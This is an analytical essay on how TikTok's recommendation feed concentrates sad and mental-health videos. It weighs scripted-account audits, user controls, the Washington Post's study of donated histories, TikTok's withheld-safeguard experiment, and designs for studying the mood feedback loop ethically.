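All the clones began with the same history, so the differences almost certainly come from what they did next. Marking videos "Not Interested" cut the share by 84% compared with continued watching, and the researchers could not distinguish the remaining share from that of accounts with no interest in cooking.

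The figure for the clones that kept watching, 30.5%, is also well below the 44.5% in the original experiment. One possible reason is that cloning copied only what the original account had watched in its feed, without the search or the 25 search results. If so, the gap is some evidence that searching, or watching the results, has a lasting effect on the feed. But TikTok may also have failed to register part of the copied history, as it did in Amnesty International's replay experiment.

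The researchers then ran a larger version of the test five times for each topic. "Not Interested" reduced topic videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each topic video before rejecting it, so TikTok seems to have given the rejection more weight than the long watch time.

Many people may never use the stronger signal, the "Not Interested" button, because they have to hold a finger down on the video or open the Share menu to find it, and swiping past is easier. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Kaplan recommends the button over swiping but warns that a feed can still fill with unwanted videos.

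### When the account starts watching again

After 200 videos of skipping or pressing "Not Interested", some accounts went back to watching videos on their old topic. Each had a twin account with the same history that kept rejecting those videos. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin over the next 200 videos.

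| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Northeastern Global News describes the finding as topics returning within minutes once a user stops pressing the button, but these accounts also began watching the videos again, which is a fresh sign of interest. The result shows that renewed watching can outweigh earlier rejections, but it doesn't show that rejections expire on their own.

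A relapse also doesn't prove that the system has stored the old interest, because the small model's feed relapses too, even though it uses only the latest batch of videos. In this model, if an account avoids sad videos until they make up just under 3% of its feed and then returns to a lingering ratio of 32/7, their share climbs to 8%, 17% and 27% over the next three batches, much as it would for a new account. To show that an old interest speeds up the return, researchers would need to compare the relapsing account with a fresh one that starts watching the topic on the same day. The fresh accounts in this experiment don't provide that comparison because they skipped every video.

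Comparing accounts that behaved identically but had different histories gives better evidence that past viewing still affects the feed. In the pilot, the clones that had an earlier interest in cooking and now skipped everything still received 16% cooking videos, about twice the 8.5% shown to a new account that also skipped everything.

Past rejections also seem to have a lasting effect. Accounts that had skipped videos relapsed about twice as often as those that had pressed "Not Interested" (11 to 5), although both groups followed the same rule once they resumed watching. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The button may also have left some accounts with so few videos on the topic that they had little to watch when they resumed, which would slow a relapse even if TikTok gave the old rejections no special weight.

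The experiments show that an account can lower the estimate as well as raise it, but that its earlier behaviour continues to affect the estimate for at least a couple of hundred videos. Someone who lingered on sad videos for a few weeks could therefore keep receiving them for a while after their habits changed.

The test may have missed a noticeable increase in some of the 14 cases without a relapse. With 200 videos per account and a 99% threshold, a rise from 5% to 12% would not count as significant.

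Feeds relapsed into sports betting least often. Its rarity in the comparison feed can't be the whole reason, since fitness was equally rare there and feeds relapsed into it more often. TikTok's stricter rules on gambling content may have left fewer videos to recommend, although with five runs per topic the difference could be luck. If a shortage of videos is the reason, a feed might return to ordinary sad videos more easily than to self-harm content, which TikTok also restricts.

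The scripts probably made it harder to escape a topic in one respect, because the accounts rejected the old subject without taking up a new one. That left the platform with no strong signal of what to show instead. Someone who loses interest in sad videos and starts watching football might see the sad ones fade faster, as the feeds of Amnesty International's mixed accounts suggest.

Mental-health videos may be harder to remove from a feed than videos on some other topics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) describes a Washington Post analysis of real users' histories. In that analysis, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one mental-health video, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics. TikTok disputes the method.

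### Deleting an interest or resetting the feed

Instagram lets some users correct the estimate more directly. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that turns part of what it has inferred about a user into a list of interests in plain words. The user can read the list and add or remove interests. The system stores removals separately from its predictions, so later viewing can't put a removed interest back on the list. This should help protect against the kind of relapse seen on TikTok.

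The protection is incomplete because removed interests can still appear in recommendations. Meta ran a randomised experiment in which some users kept the existing filter and others also had videos similar to a removed interest moved down the ranking. In the second group, the share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24% lower after 28 days. These are relative reductions, and Meta doesn't report how often removed interests reappeared with the existing filter alone.

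Guo and colleagues also asked 393 users whether the interests Instagram had listed for them were accurate, and in 7,261 ratings the users said about 88.5% were. The most common reason for an error, at 41% of the rejected interests, was that users had viewed videos or posts without any personal interest in them. Another 29% reflected passing interests, which could include whatever someone lingered on during a bad week.

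TikTok also offers a refresh that it says will completely reset the feed. Neither university experiment tested it. If it works, the account should return to something like the feed new users see, but the estimate loop could start again if the account still lingered on sad videos.

New York State is disputing in court whether every reset has worked. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports the state's claim that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, versions of safety tools that did nothing. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), the state alleges in its lawsuit that TikTok ran these tests throughout 2023 to measure the reset's effect on time spent in the app and on advertising revenue. TikTok rejects the allegations and says that, like most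 companies, it regularly tests features in real-world conditions.

If the claim is true, TikTok may already have the data for an experiment that outside researchers can't run. Both groups of users would have believed they had reset their feeds, but the estimate would have changed for only one group. If TikTok assigned people to the groups at random, comparing what they watched afterwards would show how much the old estimate had been shaping real people's feeds.

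## Do scripted accounts tell us anything about real people's feeds?

TikTok usually replies to these audits that fake accounts do not behave like people, and the objection has some merit. Most people watch many kinds of video, get bored or interrupted, and use accounts with months of history. They can also tell the app what they don't want to see. When European regulators criticised the For You feed in November 2026, TikTok said it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

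Researchers accept much of this. Mosnar and colleagues, who run scripted accounts themselves, write that simulated behaviour is often artificial and lacks the diversity of real users. But the objection combines several complaints of unequal importance: the scripts have a single interest, start from new accounts, watch for fixed times, and are too few.

### One interest, a new account and a fixed rule

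Amnesty International's mixed-interest accounts stayed under 10% mental-health videos, which is good evidence for the complaint about single-minded scripts. The 93% reported for kentucky_96 is therefore a poor forecast for someone who also lingers on football and cooking. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a 35-year-old woman who often spent more than an hour a day watching TikTok and could not get rid of videos about ADHD. About 9% of her videos concerned mental health, which was enough to bother her but far below the levels in the best-known audits.

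New accounts probably make drift look faster than it would be for most people. If an account lingers on ten sad videos, they make up 5% of a 200-video history but only 0.06% of a 16,000-video history, so a system that weighted every watched video equally would barely react in the second case. Real systems probably give more weight to recent behaviour, which would reduce the difference. None of the audits described so far ran the same script on both a new account and one several years old, so the size of the difference is unknown.

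Fixed viewing times seem to matter less. Mosnar and colleagues varied how long their accounts watched videos about a broad set of interests, including films, food, games and pets:

| Time on videos of interest | Time on other videos | Lingering ratio for videos of equal length | Effect on the feed |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% of the video | 25% | 2 | Weak |
| 200% | 100% | 2 | Slightly stronger |
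| 400% | 100% | 4 | Strong |

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that longer viewing has a stronger effect. Their results also fit the idea that the effect depends on the time spent on one kind of video relative to the rest. The effect was modest in both tests where this ratio was 2 and strong where it was 4.

This matters because few people watch a video four times. Earlier research on real viewing histories, cited by Mosnar and colleagues, found that users did not finish most of the videos they were shown. But a person can reach a ratio of 4 without rewatching anything, by staying eight seconds on sad videos and two seconds on others.

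People are also inconsistent. In the small model described earlier, which is only a rough guide, this weakens the drift toward sad videos but doesn't prevent it. An account that spends 32 seconds on every sad video and 7 on every other video ends up with a feed that is 40% sad videos. If it lingers on only half of the sad videos, chosen at random, and gives the rest 7 seconds, its average time on sad videos falls to 2.8 times its time on others, and the feed settles at 29%. If it lingers on a quarter of them, the feed settles at 15%, still three times the base rate.

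The small number of accounts makes exact figures unreliable. Mosnar and colleagues repeated four of their tests with new pairs of accounts and found no significant differences, but Amnesty International and Baumann and colleagues both saw accounts with identical scripts diverge widely, so a percentage from one account is a poor guide to what another would see. The finding that accounts which linger on a topic get more of it is much more reliable, because different teams have reproduced it with different scripts and topics.

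### How long does an audit stay true?

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok. They focused on Boeker and Urman's 2022 study and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues, which combined scripted accounts with histories donated by real users.

Much of the work went into reconstructing what the earlier researchers had done. The code for one study lacked essential parts, including the structure of its database, and the link to the other study's code was broken. The papers left out details such as how long accounts watched videos in particular tests. In some cases, accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which could have made watch time look less important than it was.

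TikTok had changed as well. About one in four items in the feed was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream. The website's structure changed several times during the study, and each change could break the software. The design called for roughly 42 accounts, and TikTok banned five towards the end of the tests and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up.

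The bans raise another possible objection, that TikTok may treat an account differently once it suspects a bot. The data TikTok returned on request gave the researchers some reassurance. The recorded watch histories almost exactly matched what the accounts had watched, although many likes and follows were missing.

The new results agreed with the old ones on some points and contradicted them on others:

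| Question | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action changes the feed most? | Following an account | Watching |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video matter? | Not much | Yes, especially at four viewings |
| How similar are the hashtags in the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | About 10% |
| How much of the feed matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

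It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from changes at TikTok. The fall from 35% to 10% may overstate how much the feed changed, because Mosnar and colleagues also report similarities of 25 to 38% among the US comparison accounts in their tests of location. They warn that measuring similarity differently can lead to completely different findings.

Their study is a good reason not to use a figure from 2021 or 2023 to describe TikTok today. It is a weaker reason to doubt the estimate loop, because watch time, the signal that audits of sad feeds rely on, turned out to matter more than earlier researchers had thought.

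### What nearly 900 people's histories show

Another way to answer the objection is to study real people. Nearly 900 US users sent their TikTok viewing histories to the Washington Post, which published its analysis in December 2025. The histories covered 14.8 million videos, an average of more than 16,000 per person, so most of these accounts were far from new. The Post sorted the videos into topics using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text, which should catch many videos that a hashtag search would miss.

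The Post wanted to know how "sticky" each topic was. For each video on a topic, it counted how many videos on the same topic the user had received among the previous 50 and how many they received among the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos that users had watched almost to the end (at least 90%) and for videos they had skipped. If watching one video in full is followed by a rise of *W* and skipping one by a fall of *K*, the number of skips needed to undo one full viewing is presumably

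*n* = *W* / *K*.

This is the source of the figures given earlier, 2.2 for mental health and 1.3 for cats or politics.

The difference matters most for people ambivalent about a topic. Suppose someone watches a share *p* of the videos on a topic to the end and skips the rest. If the effects add up, the topic holds steady when *pW* = (1 − *p*)*K*, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + *n*).

| Topic | Skips to undo one full viewing | Share watched in full at which the topic holds steady |
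|---|---:|---:|
| Mental health | 2.2 | 31% |
| Cats or politics | 1.3 | 43% |

Someone who finishes two in five mental health videos and two in five cat videos would therefore see more mental health videos and fewer cat videos over time. This is a rough guide because it ignores videos that people watch partway, but it fits the complaint of the woman with the ADHD videos, who told the Post that the cat videos she liked disappeared quickly.

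The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made people more likely to receive videos about mental health. In the Wall Street Journal's 2021 audit, kentucky_96's feed had similarly moved from relationships to depression, so the link between the two subjects isn't peculiar to one bot.

But "mental health" is a wider category than sadness, since it includes ADHD and autism, and many of the videos are funny or practical. The woman with ADHD said such videos had led her to a diagnosis that improved her life. A topic can persist in a feed without making anyone sadder, and the Post's ratio does not show how bleak the videos were.

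The participants also volunteered their data, and people who were unhappy with their feeds may have been keener to do so. That would make the group less typical, though it wouldn't obviously affect the comparison between mental health content and cat content. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

Either loop could make a topic persist in real users' feeds. The Post counted videos over the next 50 recommendations, long enough for both TikTok's estimate and the person's mood to change.

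Something outside the app, such as a bad evening, could produce the same pattern. If a person starts watching sad videos to the end that evening, the first full viewing will have few such videos before it and many after it, even if that video had little effect. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that mental health content may be sticky because people only want to engage with it sometimes.

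Researchers could script some accounts to follow a rule for mental health videos and others to follow the same rule for cat videos, then calculate the Post's ratio for each. Because scripted accounts have no moods, any gap between the two topics would have to come from TikTok's system or its supply of videos. If the gap disappeared, changes in people's attention would become a more likely explanation. Scripted accounts would add the control that donated histories lack, while the histories would still provide a record of natural behaviour.

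### Do people's controls solve the problem?

Audits whose accounts only linger and skip can't represent users who work hard to change their feeds. This matters because "Not Interested" worked much better than skipping in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

Some real users report less success. A 30-year-old woman with obsessive compulsive disorder told the Post that TikTok kept showing her videos about her symptoms, that the button no longer seemed to work, and that she had to stop using the app for a time. TikTok also lets users adjust how often 12 subjects appear through a "Manage Topics" menu, but mental health is not one of them.

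The European Commission reached a similar view in its preliminary findings. According to Martin, it concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that "Not Interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's own efforts to vary the feed are ineffective. Investigators deliberately examined legal videos that TikTok allows, so their findings are more relevant to ordinary users than a test of rule-breaking posts would be. However, outsiders can't check them while the testing methods remain secret.

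The case is still preliminary. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risks of its feed, as Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue, and regulators want the company to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos.

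### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

TikTok has run an experiment on this problem with real people. In August 2026, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential company document about a safeguard that TikTok introduced in 2021 to break up runs of similar, potentially harmful videos. TikTok withheld the safeguard from 10% of US users, about 15 million people at the time, to measure its effect on engagement.

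Engineers call this a backtest. A company gives most users a new version, leaves a randomly chosen group on the old one and compares the two. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that the test lasted up to a year. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes TikTok's internal explanation that it had to balance safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other "core metrics".

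One member of the group without the safeguard was a 16-year-old boy from New York State. TikTok's system selected him at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. In March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break its rules, and almost 10% more did break them.

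The review can't establish why he died. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a list of videos leaves out almost everything else in a person's life. The review also doesn't show that the safeguard would have changed what happened.

The review shows that a real person's feed can become as concentrated as those in the audits. The boy received about 540 videos a day, and the share with sad themes was close to the 72% in Amnesty International's hand-run Kenyan account after its feed had changed. TikTok can't attribute this feed to an unrealistic script. But TikTok reviewed this account after a death, not as part of a random sample, so the figure doesn't show how common such feeds are. The review also can't separate the two loops, because the boy's mood and TikTok's estimate could both have changed over those weeks.

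Nobody outside TikTok can say how much difference the safeguard made to the people who had it. If TikTok's limits on repetitive sad content applied to Amnesty International's accounts in 2023, they did not prevent a large drift, so the group without the safeguard may have lost less protection than it seems.

Tests like this could also affect the audits. If TikTok assigns a tenth of US accounts to an older version and includes new accounts in the draw, a researcher who opens 20 accounts should expect two to be in that group, and has an 88% chance of having at least one. Two accounts with the same script might then receive different feeds because TikTok is running different software for them, and the researcher would not be able to tell.

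TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers. It described the test as routine and said it had since refined its testing. Its internal document had recommended reducing the group without the safeguard to less than 1% of users and shortening such tests to seven days. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that such comparisons are common, but that this one was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide.

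New York State has since added the experiment to its lawsuit. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may continue to receive "the original experience" during tests. The company denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

### What a random test could reveal about people with moods

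TikTok's random assignment could answer questions that neither scripted accounts nor donated histories can. With millions of people in each group, both should have started with almost the same mix of moods, interests and viewing habits. Any later difference in their averages, beyond what chance would produce, would be an effect of the safeguard.

Write *Y* for something TikTok measures after the test begins. The average effect of the safeguard is

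effect = average *Y* with the safeguard − average *Y* without it.

If *Y* is the share of sad videos in the feed, the result shows whether the safeguard works. If *Y* is a score on a standard depression questionnaire, the result shows whether the safeguard changes how people feel. TikTok would not need to know why each person was sad, because events outside the app should affect both groups equally.

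Viewing time could provide a clue about the mood loop. If people without the safeguard received more sad videos and also began to linger longer on each one, the estimate loop alone would explain only the first change. The longer viewing would suggest that exposure had changed the people. The clue would be imperfect, because repetition might bore viewers and shorten their viewing, hiding an effect of a lower mood.

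So many users would allow much finer comparisons than any audit so far. If TikTok had surveyed 10,000 people from each group and about 10% reported serious symptoms of depression, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 0.8 percentage points.

Even that survey might miss an important effect if the safeguard mattered to only a few people. If it changed the feeds of 2% of users and lowered their rate of serious symptoms by five percentage points, the average change across all users would be 0.1 percentage points, far too small to detect with 10,000 people per group. TikTok could avoid this by surveying only people whose feeds were already heavily sad. It would have to select them by their feeds before the test began, because the safeguard itself would affect who had a sad feed later. Two per cent of 15 million is 300,000 people, plenty for a separate survey.

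The result would still show only what happens when TikTok adds one safeguard to its feed, not what TikTok as a whole does to people's mental health. If the safeguard barely changed the feeds, finding no difference in mood would not show that sad feeds are harmless.

In a letter of 19 August (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026), US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the results. They posed 13 questions, including what metrics TikTok used, whether it did any other research on the mental-health effects of its recommendations, and how the groups with and without the safeguard differed in their exposure to harmful, repetitive content. They also requested the full internal document, which was under a court seal, and set a deadline of 1 September.

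TikTok does not appear to have published an answer. It did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the letter in August. On 2 September, the day after the deadline, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) still described Blumenthal as demanding answers. Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek report on a Bloomberg story from later that week, has a headline about the document that TikTok did not want two senators to see. The headline suggests the company resisted handing over the document, but it doesn't reveal what the experiment found.

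The measures known from press reports are about engagement, such as how many people open the app each day. No mental-health outcome from the experiment is public, and it isn't clear that TikTok ever measured one.

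## What can the audits say about the loop through a person's mood?

A script's lingering ratio never changes, so the audits show that the estimate loop is enough to cause drift without a mood loop. They can't show whether people also have a mood loop, or how strong it is, because a script has no mood to change and its feed would look the same regardless.

The estimate loop also needs a difference in attention to amplify, and in an audit the researchers supply it. Jamie and colleagues, for example, gave their engaged accounts a lingering ratio of 32/7. In a person, a ratio like that might come from curiosity, a job or a low mood, and an audit can't show which, or whether the ratio was that high to begin with.

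### The same feed by two routes

In the small model described earlier, half of each batch follows the estimate and the base rate is 5%. Mood can enter the model through the lingering ratio. Suppose a viewer at first spends twice as long on sad videos as on others, so her feed drifts towards 17% sad. After ten batches, the sad videos have lowered her mood, and her ratio rises to 32/7. The table compares the sad share of her feed with that of two scripted accounts whose ratios never change.

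| Batch | Script with a ratio of 2 | Viewer whose ratio rises from 2 to 32/7 | Script with a ratio of 32/7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% | 36% |
| 10 | 16% | 16% | 40% |
| 15 | 17% | 39% | 40% |
| 20 | 17% | 40% | 40% |

By batch 20, the viewer's feed had about the same share of sad content as the second script's. A script written to linger heavily may therefore start with behavior that a person would reach only as their mood worsened. Its 40% is a fair forecast for someone who already lingers that much when they first open the app. For this viewer, it gets the final share right but doesn't show that she became sadder along the way.

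The routes differ because her feed levels off and then rises again, but a second rise is weak evidence of a change in mood. TikTok feeds have also changed abruptly for accounts that followed a constant rule, and a gradual fall in mood might not produce a plateau.

Her watch times would be more informative, because they would show the ratio going up. But the ratio could rise without a change in mood. The app may get better at picking the sad videos she prefers, which would hold her attention for longer. Familiarity could also make her watch for longer. Luis, the student in Manila, told Amnesty International that he rewatched a kind of video he might not even like because it had come to seem familiar.

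### Why the two effects don't add up

The sad share of the viewer's feed rises by 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. It is tempting to credit some of those points to the estimate and the rest to her mood, but the model doesn't allow a clean split. These are the shares at which her feed settles with each loop on or off:

| | Her ratio stays at 2 | Her ratio rises to 32/7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The feed ignores her watch time | 5% | 5% |
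| Half the feed follows the estimate | 17% | 40% |

If the feed ignores her watch time, a low mood makes her spend longer on the few sad videos she gets but doesn't bring her more of them. The change in mood adds nothing by itself. The estimate loop adds 12 points by itself, and the two together add 35, so 23 of those points appear only when both are present.

Stopping the mood loop would therefore remove 23 points, and stopping the estimate loop would remove all 35. Those figures add up to 58, more than the whole rise, so there is no single answer to how much of the drift is due to mood. There is still a definite answer to how sad the feed would have been if her ratio had stayed at 2.

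How much mood matters also depends on how strongly a person prefers sad videos at the start. In the model, raising the ratio from 1.5 to 3 increases the sad share of the feed from 9% to 31%, while raising it from 20 to 30 adds less than one percentage point. Amnesty International's hand-run accounts, with a ratio of perhaps 30, were already near the model's maximum. A mood loop would matter most for people who start with a mild preference for sad videos, and few audits imitate them.

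It could also prolong the effect of one bad day. Suppose the viewer's feed has settled at 17% sad content, and something unrelated to the app raises her ratio from 2 to 32/7 for a single batch. The next batch is 27% sad, and the share then falls to 24%, 22% and 20% over the following three batches and eventually returns to 17%.

Now suppose that any feed more than 20% sad keeps her mood low and her ratio at 32/7. The sad share instead climbs to 34%, 37% and 39%, and it stays near 40% long after the bad day. The 20% threshold is invented, and real moods are unlikely to switch at an exact point. But an account with a constant ratio could never reveal this effect, because its ratio doesn't respond to the feed.

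A person could instead tire of sad videos as they pile up and start to swipe past them, which would lower their ratio. For that person, a script that keeps lingering on sad videos overstates the drift.

### Does sad content make people seek more of it?

The most direct evidence for a mood loop is still Kelly and Sharot's web-browsing experiment. Reading negative pages lowered people's mood and led them to choose more negative pages afterwards. On average, the text they chose scored about 30% higher for negativity than the text chosen by people who had read neutral pages. But the groups overlapped a lot. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read negative pages would have chosen the more negative text only about 62% of the time.

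The experiment recorded which pages people opened but not how long they spent on each one. On TikTok, time matters most because the app picks the videos and the viewer mainly decides when to leave. Kelly and Sharot also assigned people to pages rather than moods, so some of those who read about something grim may have looked for more out of curiosity about the subject, whatever their mood.

Another of their studies suggests that the loop is weak when people browse freely. In it, 400 participants rated their mood before and after browsing the web for half an hour. Participants whose mood was one standard deviation lower beforehand viewed pages that were about 0.10 standard deviations more negative. Those who viewed pages one standard deviation more negative had a mood about 0.09 standard deviations lower afterwards. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that an initial fall in mood would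 lead to a further fall about 1% as large, so the loop would fade almost immediately.

These are correlations between noisy measurements, so the true figure could be higher. More importantly, the participants were choosing ordinary pages. The negative pages in the experiment were about 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average, and viewing just two of them clearly lowered people's mood. A feed that is 40% sad might deliver a similar concentration every day. The estimate loop could then strengthen a mood loop that would otherwise fade. No published study has tested this on a video feed, but Kelly and Sharot raise the possibility that algorithms trained on past behaviour might make the cycle worse.

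A longer study, *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026), recorded what 145 adults saw on their phones for up to a year. Software took a screenshot every five seconds while each phone was in use, and a model rated how negative and how intense each image was. About every two weeks, participants reported their symptoms of depression and anxiety.

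People reported more depressive symptoms after periods when the content on their screens had been more negative than usual for them. The link was strongest for low-intensity negative content, which describes many sad videos better than frightening ones. But people whose screen content was generally more negative than other people's were not more depressed. A feed that looks bleak to an auditor may therefore be normal for its owner, and a change from that person's norm may be more informative than the overall level of negativity.

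This study can't show whether the low mood or the negative content came first. The questionnaires covered the previous week or two, when the screenshots were also being taken, so a low mood could have led people to the negative content. The screenshots also included messages, email and everything else on the phone, not just recommended videos. The average link was small, at about 0.36 points on a 60-point depression scale for each unit of difference in tone.

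The link also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation almost five times its average. If the individual links follow a bell curve, about four people in ten would have reported fewer symptoms after more negative content. A mood loop could therefore be strong in some people and absent or reversed in others, and an average could hide these differences.

Kelly and colleagues leave open whether such loops take minutes or weeks. If they take weeks, even a person with a strong mood loop could use a new account for an hour, as in Amnesty International's first hand-run tests, and get much the same feed as a script.

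### The tester who became sadder

One person who ran a test account did report a change in mood. That report comes from Kentucky's October 2024 lawsuit against TikTok. The state's attorney general accidentally revealed passages meant to be secret, according to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

After Babel's *TikTok Is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale* reproduces a passage from a complaint against TikTok that describes employees setting up test accounts. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad content and wrote that it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble. The employee had been in high spirits lately, but wrote that so much negative content "makes me lower down mood and increase my sadness feelings". TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes".

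The employee wrote that the feed lowered their mood, but not that they then stayed longer on sad videos, which is the other half of the mood loop. This is also one remark by someone who knew the purpose of the test and may have expected the videos to be upsetting. The 20 minutes aren't comparable with results from test accounts that only linger on videos, because following an account is an explicit request for more of its videos.

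It does support the earlier worry that sad videos might affect how long someone running an audit by hand lingers on each video. Researchers can download the account's watch history to check whether the lingering ratio changed during the session.

Luis described the opposite, saying that his feed stayed sad on days when he was happy. If he had stopped lingering because he was happy, this is what the estimate loop would look like without the mood loop. The model's feed also stays sad for a while. When a viewer's ratio drops from 32/7 to 1, the sad share of the feed falls from 40% to 23%, 14% and then 9%, which is still nearly twice the base rate after three batches. Real feeds may take longer, since the model retains only the latest batch.

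His testimony doesn't rule out a mood loop at other times. He also said that his feed was mostly about mental health when he felt low, and he may have kept watching familiar videos out of habit when he felt better. A slow estimate might even help restart a mood loop, because someone who has just recovered would still get the videos that accompanied the low mood.

### Freezing a real person's lingering

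Researchers could measure how much a person's changing attention matters by copying their account and keeping the copy's attention constant. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a similar method to study political videos on YouTube. For each of 125 people, one bot kept following the person's real history while its copies switched to fixed rules. Subtracting a copy's result from the first bot's shows what the person's own choices added to the recommendations.

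On YouTube, people who had just watched several far-right videos close together tended to watch more partisan videos afterwards. Bots with the same history that only followed the recommendations did so less. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a burst was a sign of a change in the person's preferences rather than an overreaction by YouTube. A burst of sad viewing could likewise be a sign that someone's mood had already fallen.

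They varied which videos the bots chose. On TikTok, researchers would need to vary how long the clones stayed. A volunteer would donate a viewing history with watch times, as hundreds of people did for the Washington Post. The researchers would work out the person's lingering ratio in an early period, then clone the account as it stood at the end of that period. Some clones would keep the early ratio, while others would use the ratio that the person really had in each later week. The comparison is

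effect of changed lingering = average sad share with the person's later ratios − average sad share with the early ratio.

For the viewer in the model, this would be 40% minus 17%, or 23 points. The researchers should run both groups of clones at the same time, so that changes in TikTok or in the supply of videos affect them equally.

They would also need several clones of each account, because identical scripts can produce quite different feeds. If the sad shares of identical clones had a standard deviation of 15 points, five clones in each group would give a margin of error of about 19 points for one volunteer, so an effect of 23 points would barely be detectable. With ten volunteers, the margin for their average would be about 6 points.

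This design estimates how a change in lingering affects a feed, but not why the person began to linger. The cause could be a low mood, a new interest, or the app getting better at choosing sad videos. Asking volunteers to rate their mood several times a day would help show whether mood fell before lingering rose, although something outside the app could still have caused both.

### Holding the feed still

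The mood loop would be easier to see in a feed that doesn't respond to the viewer. Researchers could build a mock version of the app that plays a fixed list of videos, whatever people do, and records how long they stay on each one. This removes the estimate loop, so if a viewer starts to spend longer on sad videos, the app's predictions can't be the reason.

Suppose the researchers randomly assign adult volunteers to a list with a few sad videos or to one with many. Everyone rates their mood at intervals, then watches the same final set of sad and neutral videos. The difference between the groups' lingering ratios on that final set estimates how much exposure changes attention. If the final videos differed, one group might linger longer simply because its videos were better.

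The researchers could also test whether mood causes the change by showing half of the sadder group something cheerful and unrelated before the final set. If that raised their mood and brought their ratio back down, mood would probably explain at least part of the change. If their mood rose but they still lingered, familiarity or curiosity would be a better explanation.

The two kinds of research would complement each other, because scripted accounts can show how the sad share of a feed depends on the lingering ratio, and a fixed feed can show how the ratio depends on the sad share. Suppose someone starts with a ratio of 1.5, and it rises by 0.5 for every 10 percentage points the sad share is above the base rate. In the model, this fairly small response to each batch would make their feed settle at 27% sad, three times the 9% it would reach if their ratio stayed constant.

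Neither half of the loop is well measured yet. Most audits of sad feeds have used a single rule with heavy lingering, and Jamie and colleagues' three rules include nothing between equal viewing and a ratio of about 4.6. Accounts with ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3 would help fill that gap without exposing any volunteer to sad videos.

### What researchers can't ethically do

The most informative experiment would assign vulnerable teenagers to feeds full of self-harm content, leave both loops running for months and compare the teenagers with a control group. No ethics committee should approve it, even if the participants consented, because the harm being tested for could be severe and might be irreversible.

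Kelly and Sharot's experiment shows what is possible on a smaller scale. A university ethics committee approved it, the participants were consenting adults, and the assigned reading was only two web pages. A study with a fixed video feed could do the same by keeping exposure short and mild, excluding people at high risk and letting anyone stop. But it would measure a small, temporary dip in the mood of fairly healthy adults, and researchers couldn't safely assume the same relationship held for a depressed 14-year-old after a month.

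Companies have more scope to experiment on their users, though that doesn't make such tests ethical. Tubefilter (2026) reports that TikTok withheld its safeguard against repetitive content from some users without informing the public.

An experiment that makes feeds less sad is easier to justify than one that makes them sadder. Researchers could recruit adults whose feeds are already heavily sad and randomly give half of them a feed with fewer such videos, while the others wait a few weeks for the same change. If the first group's mood improved and they then lingered less on a standard set of sad videos, that would be good evidence for a mood loop. But the experiment would only test recovery, which may be slower than decline. Some participants may value videos by people with similar problems, so participants should be able to restore the removed videos.

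Kelly and Sharot tried a gentler intervention of this kind on web searches, labelling each result to show whether the page tended to make people feel better or worse. People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages than people who didn't. In a follow-up with 200 participants, those who chose more positive pages reported a better mood afterwards. But everyone in the follow-up saw the labels, so it can't show how much of the improvement the labels caused.

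Cloning a volunteer's account is safer for the volunteer, since only the clone receives the new recommendations. But the donated history may still reveal an illness or crisis the person has told nobody about. Researchers would need to decide in advance who will read it, how soon, and what they will do if it suggests someone is in danger.
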